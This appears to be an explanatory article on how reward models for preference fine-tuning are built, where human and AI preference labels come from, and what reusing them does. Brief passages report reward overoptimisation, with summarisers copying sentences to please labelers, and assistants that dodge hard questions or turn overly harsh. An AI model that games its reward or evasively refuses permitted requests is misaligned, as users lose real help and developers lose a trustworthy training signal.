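# Where reward models for fine-tuning language models come from, and what happens when they are reused or swapped

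## What does a reward model do in preference-based fine-tuning?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model to produce answers that people would pick over other answers to the same request. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model continues documents, so given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers usually teach the model the format of an answer first, by training it on prompts paired with good answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Quality is harder to teach this way, because many people can tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write the better one or state a rule that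 separates them.

A labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The two responses and their label make a *preference pair*. The developer then fits a *reward model* to a large collection of these pairs. A reward model is any function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a number that developers use to train a model or to select among its responses. The language model they fine-tune is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, which in this case are responses.

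The reward model scores the policy's responses in place of human labelers, who are too slow to judge all of them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned a model's writing style with 5,000 human comparisons, while the policy produced two million responses during training. The team asked labelers to compare responses instead of rating them individually because, in early trials, people struggled to give consistent absolute ratings.

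### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace its last layer, which produces the next-token predictions, with one that outputs a single number. The language model that supplies the starting weights is the reward model's *base model*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a version of GPT-3 that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning as its base model.

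A comparison only records which response won, so the developer needs an assumption that connects wins to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It says that the chance of a labeler preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

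Suppose the reward model gives one response 2.0 and the other 0.5. Since $\sigma(2.0 - 0.5)$ is about 0.82, the scores imply about an 82% chance that a labeler picks the first. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

Training then works as in any classifier. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, the loss is

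$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.20 if the labeler picked the response with a score of 2.0, and 1.70 if the labeler picked the other one. In the second case, the correction to the score gap is about four and a half times as strong. Over many pairs, the scores settle at values whose implied percentages match the labels as closely as the network allows.

The assumption is convenient but doesn't always hold. A single score per response can't represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The formula also implies that labelers almost never err when the gap between two scores is wide. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that any given answer from their contractors was random.

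The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5, and the chance is still 82%. The loss does not change either, so the training data does not determine where zero lies. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that ideal training against the scores would produce. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own, and developers choose a zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set zero at the average score for the untrained policy. Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable, so a higher score from a new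 model is not evidence of better answers.

### Training against the score

The obvious next step would be to change the policy until its expected score is as high as possible. That goes badly, because the reward model has only seen certain kinds of text and its scores on anything very different are guesswork. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started as. The objective is

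$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the region where the reward model was valid and to preserve variety in the output. Because their labelers judged only style, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

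This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the two responses from before, with scores 2.0 and 0.5, are the only possible ones and start equally likely. At $\beta = 1$, the gap of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, which gives it 82% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^{3}$, about 20, and it gets 95%.

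The best policy still gives the worse answer 18% of the time because of the penalty for diverging from the original policy. At $\beta = 1$, leaving the policy unchanged gives an average reward of 1.25, the mean of the two scores, with no penalty. Always giving the better response raises the reward to 2.0 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, for a net 1.31. The 82% mixture has an average reward of 1.73 and a penalty of 0.22, for a net 1.51, the highest of any mixture.

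The formula also implies that a response the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, so the reward can only reweight responses the model could already produce. Adding the same constant to every score has no effect, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If a team swaps in a reward model with more widely spread scores and doesn't adjust $\beta$, it unintentionally weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

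With real text, nobody can compute the solution directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Practical methods approximate the solution or aim at something close to it.

### Ways of using a score

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models are used to select training data, train the policy and choose among finished outputs.

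In **reinforcement learning**, the policy repeatedly writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, compares each score with the prediction of a second network, the value model, and limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value model. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, which cancels any constant added to all the scores. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which also removes most of the effect of the scores' spread.

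**Best-of-N sampling** draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them by a positive constant changes nothing. The method still shifts the output distribution. The KL divergence from the original distribution is usually given as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected responses, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

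**Labelling pairs for DPO.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, turns the exact solution around. If the best policy is the starting model reweighted by the reward, then the reward is recoverable from the policy, up to a constant for each prompt, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the better response went from 50% to 82% and the worse from 50% to 18%. The logarithms of those ratios are 0.49 and −1.01, and the difference is 1.5, exactly the original gap. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the score:

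$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers train the policy directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. However, they often use a reward model earlier, to create the pairs. They sample several responses to each prompt, score them with the reward model, and pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.

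### When the score keeps rising and quality does not

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard enough against it will learn to produce outputs that it scores too highly. The result is *overoptimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with a substitute for human judges. They used one large reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. As they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score fitted $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-N and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated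 to the penalty). Larger proxies and more data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, though the team warned that this could depend on their settings.

It was unclear how much data it takes to raise the peak until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed to the policy. This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of $\log n$. On that scaling, going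 from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by a factor of about 1.4, and letting the policy diverge much further than $\log M$ adds risk without increasing the gain.

The measured peaks fitted this curve closely. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better once the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape. The gold standard was again a model, and the team reweighted or selected from fixed samples without training any policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

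### How the method came about, and which parts of it travel

The method started with video games and simulated robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of clips a second or two long, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to the language model GPT-2 and added the KL penalty. People preferred the restyled text to the original model's 86% of the time, but the summarisation models mostly learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because some labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues produced InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then PPO. Labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT used nearly the same procedure. DPO followed in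 2023. In the 2026 training recipes that Lambert describes, preference tuning is one of several stages, which also include reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

In each of the three early projects, one team gathered the labels, trained the reward model and tuned the policy, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Someone else can reuse the preference data, the trained reward model or the recipe, and what they get is different in each case.

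Preference data records the labelers' choices, so the new user can train a fresh reward model on it from any base model, or run DPO on it. But the responses came from an earlier model, which may write quite differently from the new policy. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with public datasets. When they could not get the model that had written the responses, they trained a substitute starting model on the preferred ones.

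A trained reward model combines the influence of its labels and its base model in one set of weights, so the user cannot change the contribution of either without more training. Gao and colleagues used such a model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, as the gold standard in their experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a released 70-billion-parameter reward model for the same purpose.

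The recipe consists of what labelers compare, which base model to start from, the loss and the training settings. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their recipe from earlier work on style and summarisation, including that of Ziegler and colleagues. They used none of the earlier labelers' preferences and hired about 40 contractors to supply new demonstrations and comparisons.

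## Which people supply preference labels, and how are the labels collected?

Developers get human preference labels from paid annotators who follow instructions, visitors to websites that compare models, and users of chat products. Developers also use votes from forum members, who weren't thinking about training a language model when they voted on each other's posts.

### Paid annotators

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless) dataset is an early example of preference labels collected from crowdworkers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited US workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and others on Upwork, to chat with Anthropic's models. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate "red-teaming"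 task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two. Workers made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

The team mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It chose which workers to keep based on how well they wrote, without checking their labels. Roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when it made that selection, so the labels heavily reflect a few people's tastes. The team expected little fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

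In the red-teaming task, workers kept choosing the worse response, so conversations drifted towards harm. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. The resulting assistant also tended to dodge difficult questions, which *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests.

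NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 used many more people and much more detailed instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, recruited by the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the multilingual part. More than half of the annotators for general questions were in the United States, and about a third of those for code were in India or Egypt.

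These annotators judged answers to other people's questions, taken from public logs of chatbot conversations, whereas the HH-RLHF workers had written their own questions. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the question and judge the answers, since people may favor responses that agree with what they have just written. But someone reading a stranger's question has to guess what the stranger wanted.

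HelpSteer3 annotators could search the web but not use language models. They had to skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, so a reward model trained only on this dataset has almost no examples of how to handle them. For code, annotators had to consider whether it contained enough comments, which probably favors heavily commented code.

The choice of vendor may also affect the labels. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one response "better", while annotators from Translated, which handled the multilingual part, mostly chose labels near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, but note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality.

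Each HelpSteer3 annotator also wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. Most datasets contain only the choice itself, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. The Alibaba team used HelpSteer3's explanations to check language models that write a critique before picking the better response. About 20–30% of the correct picks came with a flawed critique. With only two options, a model can easily pick the right one for a bad reason, and the label alone can't reveal this. When the team also rewarded critiques that matched the human ones, the models got better at judging.

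### From a prompt to a stored pair

Suppose a HelpSteer3 prompt asks why a Python script crashes. Two different models answer it, and four annotators read both responses. Each annotator can rate Response 1 as slightly better, better or much better (−1, −2 or −3), rate Response 2 the same way (1, 2 or 3), or indicate that neither response is valid.

If four annotators give scores of 2, 2, 1 and −2, the HelpSteer3 team keeps the three that agree most (2, 2 and 1) and drops the −2, which favored Response 1. The remaining scores average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the stored label is 2, meaning Response 2 is better.

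If three annotators gave marks of 1, 1 and −1, the average would be 0.33, which rounds to zero and counts as a tie, even though two of the three preferred Response 2. The team releases ties but doesn't train reward models on them. If the marks were 2, 2 and −1, the team would remove the comparison altogether, because the marks are more than two points apart. It would also remove the comparison if even one annotator voted that neither response was valid.

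Training discards more of the information labelers provide. The standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response the labeler preferred, so "slightly better" counts as much as "much better" unless the developer modifies the loss. It does not use the written explanation. Bai and colleagues also recorded the strength of each preference, but they dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

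Annotators sometimes judge two responses equally good, and these ties can be a large share of the labels. MultiPref, another open dataset, has four annotations for each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that 26% of MultiPref's annotations were ties and ignored them when training reward models.

What labelers are asked to do also limits how many preference pairs a developer can extract. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two datasets in which people judge responses to their own prompts. In PRISM they score each response from 1 to 100, and in Community Alignment they pick the best of four. Scoring four responses gives up to six pairs and the score difference within each, while picking a favorite gives only three pairs because the other responses aren't ranked.

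### Visitors who compare anonymous models

Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and then learns which models wrote the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. In June 2026, Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes. Voters get free use of the models instead of payment.

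Hiding the models' names prevents their reputations from influencing the votes. But voters get no guidelines, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may differ from those of ordinary users. To check the votes, the team had graduate students judge 160 of the same comparisons, taking three to five minutes on each to look up facts. Voters disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed with each other, which the team attributed mostly to voters making mistakes and missing factual errors.

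Developers do not have equal access to these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In the paper's experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. The gain may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena.

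Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that period. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and for a given pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Developers can therefore combine votes from different periods more safely when the votes are on which answer is better than when they are on whether an answer is acceptable.

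### Product users who press a thumb

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products collect the less stable kind of judgment. A user sees one response, has no instructions, and usually doesn't press either button. Lambert describes this as one of the most common ways to collect feedback on models in use. OpenAI used thumbs data in one of the reward signals for a 2025 ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days.

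A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, so it does not provide the two responses to the same prompt that a preference pair requires. A developer can train a classifier to predict the rating and use its output as a score. Another option is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model on single responses marked good or bad.

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are not a random sample, and they may be reacting to an answer's tone, its speed or whether it matched their views. Agreement between raters normally can't be calculated, because nobody else rates the same response in the same conversation. Companies rarely publish how many thumbs they collect. If Chen and colleagues' result carries over from Arena to products, a thumbs-down from 2026 also reflects a higher standard than one from 2023.

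Some products occasionally show users two responses and have them pick the better one, which produces preference pairs. Lambert reproduces one such request from ChatGPT in which the two answers had almost the same content, so OpenAI would learn little from the user's choice.

### Votes left on forums

The cheapest human labels are ones that people have already produced for another purpose. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), from 2022, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities on topics from cooking to legal advice. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) explains that a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. Suppose one comment appeared at noon and has 40 points, and another appeared at three and has 60. The pair is included because the later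 comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the noon comment had the higher score, its head start might be the reason, so the pair would get no label. A similar dataset from 2023 uses votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

The rule corrects for timing, but Reddit users also vote for jokes and for views their community shares. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, tested how much this matters by fine-tuning three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on different human datasets. All three models trained on SHP ended up below the untrained baseline. Models trained on HelpSteer3 improved steadily with more data, and those trained on HH-RLHF fell in between. Restricting SHP to relevant topics and filtering by score did not close the gap.

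The votes may not be the only cause, because the team first trained each model to imitate the winning responses, which for SHP meant writing like a Reddit commenter. They then used a language model to compare the models' outputs with answers from HH-RLHF. The experiment is therefore better evidence against training a chatbot directly on Reddit comments than against fitting a reward model to Reddit votes.

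### How much labelers agree, and what they cost

| Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and HH-RLHF crowdworkers (Bai and colleagues) | about 63% |
| Arena visitors and graduate students (Chiang and colleagues) | 73–83% |
| Two graduate students, on the same Arena comparisons | 79% and 90% |
| Two members of the research team, on helpfulness (Banerjee and colleagues) | 80% |
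| The same two, on summaries | 60% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 63% is low. Two people would agree at about that rate if each independently picked the better response about 75% of the time and all pairs were equally hard. Even a perfect reward model would then match only about 75% of individual labels.

Agreement also depends on which responses people compare. The two students agreed 90% of the time when comparing GPT-4-Turbo with the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and 79% when comparing it with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Labeling gets harder as models improve and their answers become more alike.

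HelpSteer3 uses a different statistic, weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It reports a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their filtering, which removes outlying annotations and contested comparisons. Because the figure measures agreement in the cleaned dataset, it is weaker evidence of how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

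Prices are harder to find. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30, based on a 2022 red-teaming project for which Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers and released roughly 45,000 examples. A machine-labelled pair cost them one or two cents. The human figure covers only crowdworkers' labor. HelpSteer3 needed three to five people for each comparison, many of them specialists, so each comparison probably cost much more. Its vendors describe their pay policies but don't give rates. Translated promises at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs.

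Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer often throws away much of the early data while both sides work out the instructions.

### Why the policy's own responses are the best ones to label

A reward model trained only on comparisons of clumsy answers may learn to penalize obvious mistakes but learn little about what separates a good answer from an excellent one. Fine-tuning then moves the policy towards better answers, few of which have labels. Developers therefore prefer *on-policy* data, meaning labels on responses from the policy itself or, in Lambert's looser use of the term, from the same family of models.

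Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 of their comparisons over about five weeks. Roughly every week, they trained new models on the labels so far and had crowdworkers compare the new models' answers. These answers were better, so the dataset gained comparisons of high-quality answers, on which the reward models had been less accurate. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models. The team suspected that its workers had also improved over the project, so it ran a further experiment with equal amounts of data to separate the effects.

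Lambert notes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, though published recipes such as Meta's for Llama 2 also involved repeated rounds of collection. Reused datasets are on-policy only by chance. For example, HelpSteer3's responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose licenses allowed commercial use, and SHP's come from Reddit users.

### How much of the human data is open

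According to Lambert's edition of 29 November 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One reason is that vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to release the data.

Several newer datasets come close without changing this:

- **HelpSteer3** has public data, public guidelines and a license that allows commercial use. *RightDiff* (2026) still used it in November 2026 to train new reward models. But NVIDIA built its best reward models for the project on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned with preference data that it has not released.
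- **The French government** runs its own comparison site, *compar:IA*. According to *compar:IA* (2026), it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, about six times as many as HelpSteer3 has comparisons, with some 89% of the data in French. The project releases datasets, but they do not come with a model trained on them.
- **Arena** shares a portion of its votes with researchers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from the time when the site used that name, accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. The much larger log that Chen and colleagues used, with 1.8 million votes, contains no prompts or answers, so nobody can train a reward model on it.

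Less is public about labeling at the leading laboratories. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, even though they had the strongest models to label with. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, but that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones is unknown. Ouyang and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues, described their labelers in 2022, before ChatGPT gave the laboratories millions of users whose feedback they could collect.

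## When can a model or a program supply the labels instead of people?

The training loss for a reward model works the same way no matter who or what chose the better response, so a developer can ask a language model to choose, which produces *AI feedback*, or run a program that checks the responses. Programs are reliable when an answer is clearly right or wrong. Language models can label almost anything cheaply, but their labels can have biases that more data will not remove.

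### How AI feedback is made

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced all those for harmlessness with labels from a language model. An assistant wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harm. A second language model, the feedback model, was given the conversation and a written principle, and compared the two responses as options A and B. One principle asked which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust than using a single principle.

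The label came from the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two options. Suppose it gave A 70% and B 30%. The team used those percentages as the training target, without rounding them to a win for A. With $\Delta$ as the score of A minus the score of B, the loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, a score gap of about 0.85. With a rounded label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Unrounded labels worked much better. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at about 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

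The team trained its reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of the difference is probably due to a change in instructions, because the team told these crowdworkers to penalize evasive answers, which the workers who supplied the older human labels had tended to reward. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

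A year later, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, applied AI feedback to general chat. They used GPT-4 as an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses. The procedure had four steps:

1. The team gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets.
2. For each instruction, it drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and each wrote a response.
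3. GPT-4 read the four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of what each rating meant and had to give reasons.
4. The team averaged each response's four ratings and paired higher-rated responses with lower-rated ones.

Suppose the four responses have averages of 4.75, 4.0, 4.0 and 2.5. The pair tied at 4.0 gets no label, so five of the six possible pairs remain. The full dataset has 340,025 pairs.

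If the best answers had always come from the same model, a reward model could have learned to recognize that model's style. The pool therefore included models of different sizes from the same series, so that similar styles appeared at different levels of quality.

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the response people preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human datasets. Adding training data from three of those datasets raised the average to 71.0%, but accuracy on the fourth hardly changed (65.1% and 65.2%). The human data mainly helped the reward model predict labels from the same sources.

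### Labels made by programs

If a math problem has a known answer, a developer can sample several solutions, have a program compare their final answers with the known one, and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For code, the program runs unit tests, which check whether a function returns the expected output for given inputs. These labels don't depend on anyone's taste, but they can't rank two correct solutions by clarity. The program can also label a math solution correct when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

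Another approach is to make the worse response on purpose. To create the Code-Preference-Pairs dataset, its builders introduced bugs into existing programs and paired each broken version with a corrected one. They removed comments that pointed to the error, since a reward model could otherwise learn to look for the comments. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this dataset as training data. Math-DPO-10K pairs a correct step in a long solution with an incorrect alternative.

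*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) extends this idea to questions whose answers no program can check. The team slightly changed a prompt so that it was off topic, had a strong model answer the changed prompt, and used that answer as the bad response to the original. The good response came from a weaker model, so the reward model can't succeed by simply favoring the stronger model's writing.

Pairs of broken and correct work are too narrow to use alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. The models trained on Code-Preference-Pairs and the math dataset scored 61.6 and 60.2, against 68.8 for UltraFeedback and 68.2 for the human-labeled HelpSteer3. Even on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, both scored about four points below the UltraFeedback model. Developers therefore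 tend to mix such pairs with broader data.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combined people and models

Tens of millions of preference pairs were already public, but many of the labels were poor. Liu and colleagues at the company Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources. Over 99% contained prompts or responses written by language models. The team wanted to use a small amount of human work to decide which labels to keep.

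It started with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and how an annotator should decide. People then checked a portion of the pairs, using search engines for facts and language models to run code, but they could not leave the decision to a model. The team called the human-verified labels *gold* and the labels from language models *silver*.

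The first stage repeated three steps eight times:

1. **Train.** The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and kept the version that was most accurate on the gold ones.
2. **Find weak spots.** For each gold pair, it looked at the probability $p$ that the reward model gave to the correct choice. If $p$ was 0.5 or less, it retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. Otherwise, it retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A gold pair at 60% brought in four new pairs, and one at 95% brought in a single pair.
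3. **Label.** Several language models voted on each retrieved pair, with similar gold pairs and their human labels in the prompt as examples. These votes became new silver labels, while annotators added more gold ones.

This stage covered fewer than a million pairs. The second stage handled the rest without people, using two reward models: the best one from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified labels. If a pair's existing label matched the best reward model's preference, the team kept the pair. Otherwise, language models labeled it, again with gold examples in the prompt. A further filter kept only pairs whose labels matched the gold reward model and either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labels.

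The team used the 26 million pairs that remained to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them back. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were backwards. When people checked a random sample of reversed pairs, they agreed with the new label 92% of the time.

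### How much the human labels added

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the seed data did not improve the reward model. The team then compared filtering with and without human labels over the eight rounds of the first stage. The scores below are benchmark averages from an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the dataset.

| Treatment of the data | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
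| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, rejected labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human labels | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human labels, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human labels added about five points after eight rounds, and more than eight when the rejected labels were also reversed. Without human guidance, reversing labels had almost no effect, probably because the models were less accurate at identifying wrong labels.

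In a separate experiment, most of the benefit of human annotation came from letting annotators check their answers. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the model-written notes, and to 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and language models. Filtering by language models alone had gained 0.1 points in another test, so an unaided person was only slightly more useful than a model. For objective questions, the team had language models mark responses as correct or incorrect before an annotator read them.

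The team also relabeled its gold pairs in different ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals. Language models alone matched 75% on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones, people without language models matched 81% and 76%, and language models that saw similar human-labeled examples matched 93% and 84%. This comparison favors the combined method, because the original labels also came from people working with models and model-written guidelines.

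Liu and colleagues say that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. The true number may be roughly 100,000, since the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. Fewer than 20 annotators did the work, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and some of the researchers labeled pairs without pay.

### The case for AI feedback

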